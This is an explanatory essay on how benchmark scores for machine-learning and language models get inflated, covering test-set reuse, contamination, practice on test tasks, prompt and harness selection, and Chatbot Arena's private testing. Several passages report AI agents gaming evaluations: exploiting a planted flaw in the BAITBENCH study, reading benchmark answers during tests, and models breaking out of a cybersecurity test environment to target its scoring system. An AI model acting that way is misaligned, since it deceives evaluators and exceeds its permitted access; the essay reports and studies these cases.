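One explanation is that researchers already behave as if they were using the Ladder, because they care only whether their model beat the previous best. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, calls this the leaderboard principle. Blum and Hardt argue that researchers who ignore all other differences in score use little more information than the Ladder would have released.

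Another explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models are very similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models made mistakes independently. When two models almost always succeed and fail on the same images, a lucky choice of images raises both scores, so testing the second model adds little risk of overfitting.

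Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard formula gives about 257,000 models if they are all fixed in advance, and accounting for the similarity between models raises this roughly fourfold. Similarity also helps when developers use earlier scores to choose new models, but the guarantee then depends on the similarity among all the models a developer might have gone on to test.

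Arora and Zhang's explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. A description of b bits can pick out at most 2^b models. Replacing k with 2^b in the formula for models fixed in advance gives an error of about √(b/n), however many models researchers have tried. The description can be short even for a modern network with millions of parameters, because another researcher can rebuild an equivalent network from the training data and a short recipe. Listing the parameters instead would make b far too large.

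The recipe must not assume any knowledge that researchers gained from the test set. Arora and Zhang therefore imagine its reader as a Rip van Winkle, an expert who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. This expert understands "train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is older than ImageNet. But the recipe must explain batch normalisation in full, since researchers may have adopted it because it did well on this test set.

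"Rip van Winkle's Razor" estimates that a recipe for ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how English text is counted and how much the expert reading the recipe already knows. The network's measured error was 4.5%, counting a prediction as wrong when the correct label was not among its top five guesses. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most 7.4% using the shortest estimate, or 9.5% using the longest. These bounds rule out severe overfitting, but the true error could still be three to five points higher than the measured error.

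### Tuning directly on the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured the effect of using test data to choose *hyperparameters*. These are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The standard rule in textbooks is to choose them with a separate validation set, but the paper lists several influential projects, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa, that tuned and reported results on the same data.

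They used two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the small MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from GLUE. For each benchmark, they took eight types of model and repeated the following procedure 30 times per type:

1. Draw new training, validation and test sets.
2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
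4. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

This took 36,000 trained models. The table shows the range of average gains across the eight types.

| Benchmark | Gain from tuning on the test set | Runs with no gain | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 points | 48% | None |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 41% | None |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.26–2.81 | 26% | None |
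| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99–1.58 | 13% | One neighbouring pair swapped |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20–0.85 | 20% | One neighbouring pair swapped |

When a run showed no gain, it was nearly always because both methods had picked the same model. Average gains were usually smaller than the normal variation between runs. The models that swapped places were only 0.30 points apart on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA, and first place never changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should report test-set tuning openly instead of treating it as a cardinal sin.

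The ranking held because every model got the same advantage. If the runner-up alone had been tuned on the test set, its average score would have exceeded the leader's on MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC. On MRPC, RoBERTa would have scored 87.1%, against 86.2% for the leader, DeBERTa.

Random search is also a mild form of reuse. It ignores earlier scores, so it is more like testing models fixed in advance than choosing new models based on past results. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from each result could overfit more, and that their experiment covers one search with 30 trials, not years of work by many teams.

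### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt concludes from this kind of evidence that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, not for measuring their absolute accuracy. PNASNet scored 82.9% on the original images, but its accuracy changed by more than ten points when the images were chosen slightly differently. Models that were clearly better on the old images were still better on the new ones. Hardt's talk *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024) treats this as a question of external validity, meaning whether a ranking found on one dataset holds on others.

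Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges the usual complaints about gaming, narrow research goals and poor transfer to the real world. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that benchmarks could still produce progress despite these faults, because a developer choosing which of two methods to build on only needs to know which one ranks higher.

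Other uses need the score itself. A ranking cannot show whether a model has reached human level or crossed a danger threshold.

The evidence for stable rankings is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. Hardt co-wrote the Ladder, Kaggle and model-similarity papers, and several of his co-authors wrote the ImageNet retest. The retest and the model-similarity paper covered only image classifiers, though the Kaggle competitions covered a wider range of tasks. Fregonara and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, provide a more independent check that includes language tasks.

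### Leads of less than a point

The ImageNet ranking was stable across models whose original scores ranged from 21% to 83%. ResNet-152 led AlexNet by 22 points, which was too large a gap to reverse. The order did change among the top models, where the gaps were small. PNASNet scored 0.4 points higher than NASNet on the old images, but the two were level to one decimal place on the new ones. PNASNet fell from first place to third, and NASNet rose from fourth to first.

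The Kaggle study also cannot determine the order of close competitors. Roelofs and colleagues left changes in rank out of their analysis because nearly tied entries swap places by chance, even without overfitting. They describe the possible overfitting among top entries as small, typically under one percentage point, but an effect of that size can decide which model ranks first on a saturated benchmark.

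The problem remains even when the models are similar. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of a model, and any two of them disagree on only 2% of a test's 500 questions. The highest-scoring version is still expected to beat the group's average by about 0.8 points through luck, or by 1.3 points on a test the size of GPQA Diamond.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) found that the scores of neighbouring systems in the SWE-bench Verified top ten differed by less than the errors in the benchmark's own tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each system's passes did, so much of the reordering may be due to chance.

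The reassuring results therefore apply to models that are several points apart on large test sets, and much less to the top models on a small, saturated one. They also depend on developers learning about the test only through its scores. A language model's training data may include the questions, so researchers have also retested such models on newly written maths problems.

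## Training towards the test

Scores reveal a test set's answers slowly, but a language model's training data can contain the questions themselves, rewordings of them, or thousands of exercises of the same kind. Developers add some of this material deliberately and collect the rest by accident. How much the material improves the capability the test is meant to measure, rather than just the score, depends partly on how closely it imitates the test.

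### Copies and rewordings of test questions

The crudest way to train towards a test is to train a model on its questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark that Olmo 3's developers use to report results. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

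Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 500 ZebraLogic puzzles, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 points on those puzzles and by 6.5 points on the other half of the benchmark. The model therefore gained about five points from having seen particular puzzles. The rest of the gain carried over to new puzzles, so the model learned something general even from the benchmark's own questions, though perhaps only how to handle this puzzle format.

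Developers usually try to remove test questions from training data by searching for passages that share a long run of words or characters with a question. This search misses reworded questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4's scores after training on reworded test questions.

Spiesberger and colleagues therefore looked for *semantic duplicates*, training texts that teach a model how to solve a test question but share little of its wording. They found at least one for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They rebuilt the filters that several developers have described, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

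The definition of a duplicate is broad, however, and includes texts that solve a more general problem or supply the key idea. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is a program that does so by a different method. Such programs are common in programming courses. The 100% figure for MBPP may therefore be due as much to how ordinary the exercises are as to a leak.

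The training experiments are more informative than the counts. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, training on duplicates of half the puzzles raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Training on similar texts that did not match any puzzle barely changed it. In a more realistic test, duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, the estimated rate in real data, and accuracy on unseen MuSR puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points. But the search of Olmo 3's data had found no MuSR duplicates, so this experiment does not show that duplicates inflated Olmo 3's own MuSR score.

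Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization* because the gain extends to new questions from the same benchmark but no further.

Some developers now check whether training tasks resemble test items in meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-copies and similar meaning.

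### Synthetic data

Developers now train language models partly on text that other models wrote. A developer who wants to improve a model's mathematics can generate thousands of problems that resemble a maths benchmark. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* warns that such data may reflect the uses the test covers rather than the wider range of uses people have for a model. The model can then improve, but by less than its score suggests.

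The gap can be larger when a language model also grades the benchmark. GPT-4 usually graded answers on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. A developer could therefore train a model on text written by GPT-4 and raise its score by teaching it GPT-4's style, without making it more accurate.

### The GSM1k retest of 2024

Researchers can write new questions to find out how much of a score depends on having seen particular items. GSM8K contains 8,500 grade-school maths problems from 2021, and by June 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues created GSM1k, a matching test of 1,205 new problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

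People wrote these problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and had to write a problem that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, since language models do worse with large numbers.

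Harder test items had complicated the ImageNet retest, but Zhang and colleagues checked that their new problems were not harder than the old ones. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Other people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem shown with four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The scores of the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

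Overfitted models could still do mathematics. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

The leading models' scores may have dropped so little because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

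If a model can solve 95% of new problems, remembered answers can add at most 5 points to its score on the old ones. With about 1,200 problems in each test, a difference between two scores near 95% must be about 1.7 points to be statistically significant. The GSM1k result therefore rules out large inflation among the leading models of 2024, but not one-point inflation, which could decide which model ranks first on a saturated benchmark.

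Leaked questions explain only part of the overfitting. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign of having seen it, tended to have larger drops in their scores, but the correlation was moderate. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this taught it the right chains of reasoning for GSM8K. Developers may also have trained models on similar problems they collected, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

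### What newer retests add

Other researchers have altered existing maths problems instead of writing new ones. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which models with high scores often failed when the researchers changed names or numbers, or added an irrelevant clause. If a model fails when the names change, that suggests it depended on familiar wording. Failure after an irrelevant clause is added is weaker evidence, because the clause may make the problem harder for anyone.

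The 2026 training experiments show that a retest like GSM1k can also miss overfitting. Practice on MuSR-style puzzles added 20 points to MuSR scores, but scores rose as much on unseen puzzles as on the practised ones, so a retest with new MuSR puzzles would have shown no drop.

### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can train a model on a benchmark's type of task without showing it any of the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this *training on the test task*. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data and choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores. Many developers began describing such practices in late 2023.

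Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the comparison had to allow for this. They estimated the number of operations used in training, C, as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. Then they fitted this equation:

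accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the point at which models begin to beat it, and α is how fast accuracy then rises. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computing power. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training before testing them again. Each model trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths exercises before GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. The newer models' remaining lead was half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant.

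They also reproduced the lead artificially by training one copy of each of several older models on practice material for the tests. These copies scored 8.6 points higher than the other copies on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. The difference disappeared when both copies were trained further on practice material.

Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from handling the multiple-choice format better. When models were scored on the probability they assigned to each answer, without seeing a list of options, newer models no longer had a significant lead. ARC and HellaSwag are normally scored this way, and newer models had no clear lead on them. When the same questions were made multiple-choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points, but this lead disappeared once every model had trained on MMLU-style questions. Memorisation of test questions would not explain this pattern.

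Practice of this kind raises the MMLU score much more than it raises knowledge. It can also make the score a better measure of knowledge if every model gets it. Before practice, the Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than both Pythia and Llama 2. After practice, all three families followed nearly the same trend, with accuracy depending on computing power, so Pythia's poor scores had partly reflected its unfamiliarity with the test.

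GSM8K is a less clear case, because training on 600,000 maths exercises may well teach a model mathematics. The 19-point lead disappeared, which shows that a modest amount of training could give any model the newer models' advantage. That advantage may still have been useful to someone using a newer model as released.

The study also provides little evidence about progress from greater computing power, since it compared models at equal computing power. Repeating it on today's leading models would require their developers' cooperation, because outsiders usually can't retrain a model whose parameters are secret.

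### Reinforcement learning on look-alike tasks

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble a benchmark, such as fixing bugs until a set of tests passes. Thousands of attempts at real bugs can improve a model's programming as well as its score, but the model can also learn incorrect fixes that happen to pass the tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports 324 confirmed wrong fixes among 5,016 recorded attempts in SWE-smith, a training dataset for programming agents. A model trained on such attempts may score higher on a benchmark with similarly lenient tests while becoming less reliable elsewhere.

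AI agents can now do this kind of optimisation themselves by building a model, testing it and revising it. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) told seven agents to get the best possible score on a public test set, which contained a planted flaw. Exploiting the flaw would raise the public score but not the score on a hidden test set. In two of the three tasks, the agents could also learn a real pattern from the data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no method could consistently beat 50% without exploiting the flaw.

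The agents' final solutions exploited the flaw in 57.1% of runs. A warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. On the coin-flip task, the solutions judged to be cheating typically scored 25 points lower on the hidden set, compared with half a point for the others. These results show that an instruction to raise a public score can produce overfitting even when a legitimate solution is available. Because Prasad and colleagues planted the flaws, the figures don't measure how often agents overfit in ordinary research.

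### Tuning the harness

A developer can also raise a score without retraining the model, by changing the harness it runs in. A better way to search a large project would also help with other programming tasks, so it makes the model and harness together more capable. Instructions tailored to how one benchmark is graded raise only that benchmark's score.

The effect of the harness varies. Dan and colleagues found that the choice of harness affected cost more than accuracy for freely downloadable models on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* treats each combination of model, harness and settings as a separate entry, so a reader can't mistake a gain from the harness for an improvement in the model.

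### Looking up answers during the test

An agent with access to files or the internet may find and copy the answers during the test, which raises its score without changing its capability. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding agent index in June 2026 because of such copying.

A month earlier, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an audit by Datacurve had found Claude models reading the answers on existing benchmarks. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it makes DeepSWE, the benchmark that replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the index. But others found the same problem, including Scale AI when it checked one leading model's results. Dan and colleagues also describe a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro, called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking access to the answers turned 186 of one model's passes into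 failures. Only 15 results changed from failure to pass, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the difference.

Programmers normally look things up as they work, so it is hard to separate legitimate research from copying the answer. Artificial Analysis lets agents on its current terminal tasks install software and read documentation, but gives no credit if an agent obtains a copy of the answer. An agent that searches for the answer, fails to find it and then solves the task still gets credit. A second AI model checks a record of everything the agent did, so the score also depends on how well that model detects copying.

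### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the remedies that fail to stop it.

| Type | What reaches the model | A remedy that fails | A remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, copied or reworded | Matching exact words, if the question is reworded | Keeping the questions private |
| Derivative | The document on which the question is based | Keeping the questions private | Checking sources, or combining several in one question |
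| Temporal | The outcome that the model is supposed to predict | Checking the question's sources | Asking about outcomes unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the questions | Writing new questions after training | Changing surface details and comparing scores |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Any control on training data | Isolating the test and reviewing the agent's actions |

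For example, a private medical benchmark based on published case reports has derivative contamination if the model was trained on those reports. Even if nobody leaked the questions, the model can recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. Keeping a test private therefore solves only the first of the five problems.

Acquired contamination occurs during a particular run, so a benchmark's makers cannot certify in advance that a score will be free of it. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into another organisation's systems. OpenAI, which developed the models, first reported that they had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they were targeting the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues treat interference with scoring as separate from contamination, because it gives the model no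 information about the answers.

The categories are harder to apply than they look in the table. Two outside coders used them to judge what 41 documents, including model releases and evaluation papers, disclosed about contamination and test conditions. Their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found no document that addressed all five types, but they agreed too little for more detailed counts of who disclosed what to be reliable.

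### When practice is ordinary learning

Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination only if it lets a model score well without relying on the claimed capability. By that definition, much of what this section describes might not be contamination. Doing a hundred fractions exercises before a fractions exam isn't considered cheating, because the exercises usually raise a pupil's mark by making the pupil better at fractions.

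Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also regard practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train.

Training towards a benchmark is most like studying for an exam when the benchmark is a valid test of a well-defined skill. A student who practises fractions learns most of what a fractions exam is meant to measure, but practising MMLU's format mainly teaches a model to choose among four options, which few users need.

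Testing a model on related tasks it has not practised can help show whether it learned the subject or the test format. Suppose a developer trains a model on multiple-choice chemistry questions. If the model learned chemistry, it should also do better on chemistry questions without answer options, and if it learned the format, it should do better on multiple-choice history questions. It may improve on both, and the sizes of the two gains would then show how much it learned of each.

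The best direct evidence so far points towards shallow learning, but its control tests were imperfect. Spiesberger and colleagues used a set of detective puzzles to check for transfer from MuSR. Olmo 3 scored about 28% on these, against 24% for guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. The control for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that better logic might not help much with.

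HumanEval was a closer match for MBPP, since both consist of short programming problems. But HumanEval has so few problems that a real improvement of one point could go undetected, and the leaders on a saturated benchmark are often less than a point apart.

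## P-hacking an evaluation: choosing after seeing the score

A developer can also raise a published score without more training, by running the evaluation in several ways and publishing the best result. Scientists call this *p-hacking*. The p-value of a result is the probability that chance alone would produce something at least as striking, and by convention researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

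A researcher who tests 20 separate effects, none of them real, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the researcher publishes only that one, readers see a significant p-value and can't know about the other 19 tests. Trying 20 analyses of the same data also raises the chance of a false positive, but by less, because the analyses overlap.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University. The lab reported that people overeat from larger plates and that cartoon stickers get children to eat more apples. Investigators later found that it had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 of the lab's papers, and Wansink resigned.

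### The choices open to a team

Developers seldom publish a p-value with a benchmark score, but a team that evaluates a language model makes many similar decisions, and it can often see the score before settling them:

- Prompt. The team writes the instructions, picks any worked examples and decides on the answer format.
- Harness. The team decides which tools the model gets, how much of its earlier work it can see, when it runs out of time and what happens after a crash.
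- Sampling and voting. The team can average several attempts, take the model's most common answer, or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.
- Checkpoint. Training produces many saved versions of a model, and the team can test several before it picks one.
- Items. The team can leave out tasks that fail to run, or repair them. For an early Muse Spark model, Meta fixed the tests of three SWE-bench Verified tasks. It disclosed the repair, which could change the score by at most 0.6 points.
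- Baseline. The team chooses the rival models, their settings and whose measurements of them to use.
- Benchmarks. A team that has run 20 benchmarks can publish the eight on which its model did best.

These choices multiply. Four prompts, three harness settings, two sampling methods and five checkpoints give 120 combinations.

### The best of N equal runs

Suppose a team runs one model N times on the same questions, and the scores follow a normal distribution around the model's average. The best score is x if one run lands on x and the other N − 1 land below it. Averaging over all values of x gives the expected lead of the best run over the average, in standard deviations:

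E(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a run lands below x.

The standard deviation to use is the one between runs, which is smaller than the standard error of the score. All the runs share the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises every run's score equally.

Suppose a model always gets 470 of 500 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 96%. Only the 20 uncertain questions vary between runs, so the standard deviation is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.2 questions. That is 0.45 percentage points, about half the standard error of 0.88 points.

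| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run | Lead in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.25 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |

The best of ten runs would therefore score about 96.7%, and the best of a hundred about 97.1%. On a benchmark where the leaders are half a point apart, a model no better than its rivals could take first place with the best of ten runs.

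When the runs use different prompts or checkpoints, their scores vary more because some versions really are better at the test. Repeating the winning run then removes only the part of its lead that came from luck. The real advantage that remains can still mislead readers if the rival model was run only once, with an untested prompt.

### How it happens without intent

When a score is disappointing, teams often look for a fault in the set-up, fix something and run the test again, but they scrutinize a pleasing score less. This is more common than deliberately picking the best of ten runs, which few teams do.

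Suppose a team reruns the test once whenever the first score is below the model's true average, and then keeps the second score whatever it is. Half the time, the team keeps the first score, which is 0.8 standard deviations too high on average. The other half of the time, it keeps the second, which is correct on average. The published score is therefore 0.4 standard deviations too high on average, even though the team never chose the higher of two scores.

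### Prompts for embedding models

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much scores depend on the prompt alone. They studied *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search engines use these models to find relevant documents. Many newer embedding models also accept a short instruction describing the task, and the MTEB benchmark lets each developer supply their own.

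The study tested six freely available models on 11 tasks. Three language models wrote about 40 plausible instructions per task, which the researchers checked by hand. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be higher than the median score from these instructions, so a user who wrote their own sensible instruction should usually expect a somewhat lower score than the published one.

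Prompt choice also made some published scores too low. On some tasks, the BGE family of models did much worse with its default prompts than with nearly any of the alternatives.

The standard deviation across prompts had a median of 2% to 6% of the score, but it reached 30% to 45% on individual tasks for the BGE models. If one model used its best prompts while the others kept their defaults, bge-large rose from fifth place to third. If the others used their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which normally came last. Someone writing a paper that compares six models can choose the prompts for all of them, although a developer on a public leaderboard can't choose its rivals' prompts.

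Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt *prompt hacking*, and stress that a developer may simply report whichever prompt worked best during development. Another innocent explanation is that the developer may have trained the model with the published instruction, in which case the model should do better with that wording than with someone else's. The study covers only small models and English tasks, so it doesn't show how sensitive the largest chatbots are to prompt wording.

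A good prompt also helps anyone who uses it. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that trying a few prompts could gain up to ten percentage points with very little effort. The published score is then misleading to users unless they copy the prompt.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness can matter far more than the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described an investigation into why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%.

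The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarises a long record instead of cutting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

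The benchmark's organisers later tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on non-public games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a top score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses the provider's own features. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, and that figure is the best of the six scores. With the provider's features, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%, so picking the best level added 1.6 points to the average. The harness made a much larger difference. At the highest effort level, the score was 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other.

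*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports the two scores, and its title attributes the result entirely to the harness. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features switched on, though on different games, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% probably comes from the model.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with that interface. OpenAI replies that a test should match how people actually use the model. Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in the second. It also began its investigation because the score looked too low, and unintentional selection usually starts this way. A company has less reason to look for settings that make its score too high.

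ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, again only with the provider's features.

### The coding-agent releases of September 2026

Most launch announcements disclose less than ARC Prize does. In early September 2026, four companies released models and published scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warns that these scores, which look like places on one leaderboard, come from separate evaluations whose conditions the companies only partly disclosed.

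The top three scores are also close. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to Epoch AI, so the 1.7-point gap between Meta's model and Google's amounts to about two tasks.

Meta did disclose its harness. The company blog Tenten (2026) says Meta used mini-SWE-agent, the same harness as the public DeepSWE leaderboard. But Meta ran the test itself, and on 4 September the leaderboard did not yet list the result. The score also came from a "max reasoning" version that customers could not use. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Meta was holding this version back for extra safety testing, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) says it would be released soon.

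Artificial Analysis tested the version customers could use and gave it 61 on its composite index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1, which had the lowest of the four DeepSWE scores, led the index with 66. The index covers skills besides programming, so it doesn't refute Meta's score. But a buyer would get a very different impression from it of which model is ahead.

Two companies can publish very different scores for the same model on nominally the same benchmark. The table compares figures that Marie took from Anthropic's announcement with those in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

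| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Marie suspects differences in the benchmark's revision, harness, tools, budgets or scoring. Anthropic and Meta both put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, so each company's comparison may be sound on its own, but mixing their scores can mislead. Meta's own model scored 49.6%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for Opus 5, although Opus 5 was slightly ahead in Meta's table.

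The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher, so a company that published results under only one rule could choose the winner. Meta gives two results for OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer. Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3% to 66.9% with partial credit, but trails it by 31.4% to 32.0% under all-or-nothing scoring.

Marie also found that companies take the scores in their comparison tables from several sources. For example, OpenAI's table repeats a row of four rival scores from Anthropic's announcement and adds one of Google's. He accepts quoting a published score if the test conditions match, but objects that the new model may get a fresh test, a careful search for good settings and the highest reasoning effort, while its rivals are listed with older or lower-effort results.

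Even a careful evaluation may be hard for outsiders to repeat. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google (2026) averaged five runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which avoids picking a lucky one. But it ran them in an internal version of its own harness, so other researchers can't easily tell how much it contributed to the score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena provides the most detailed case of selection before publication. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

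P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published score is a logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find out who was testing unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 contests from the site themselves from January to March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity.

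"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena at once and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic labs and suspect that only some providers knew private testing was possible.

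Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage with a family of versions whose true scores averaged 1200. In their summary, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures conflict because the expected best of 20 cannot be lower than the expected best of ten. By the formula above, the first result requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second requires only 27.

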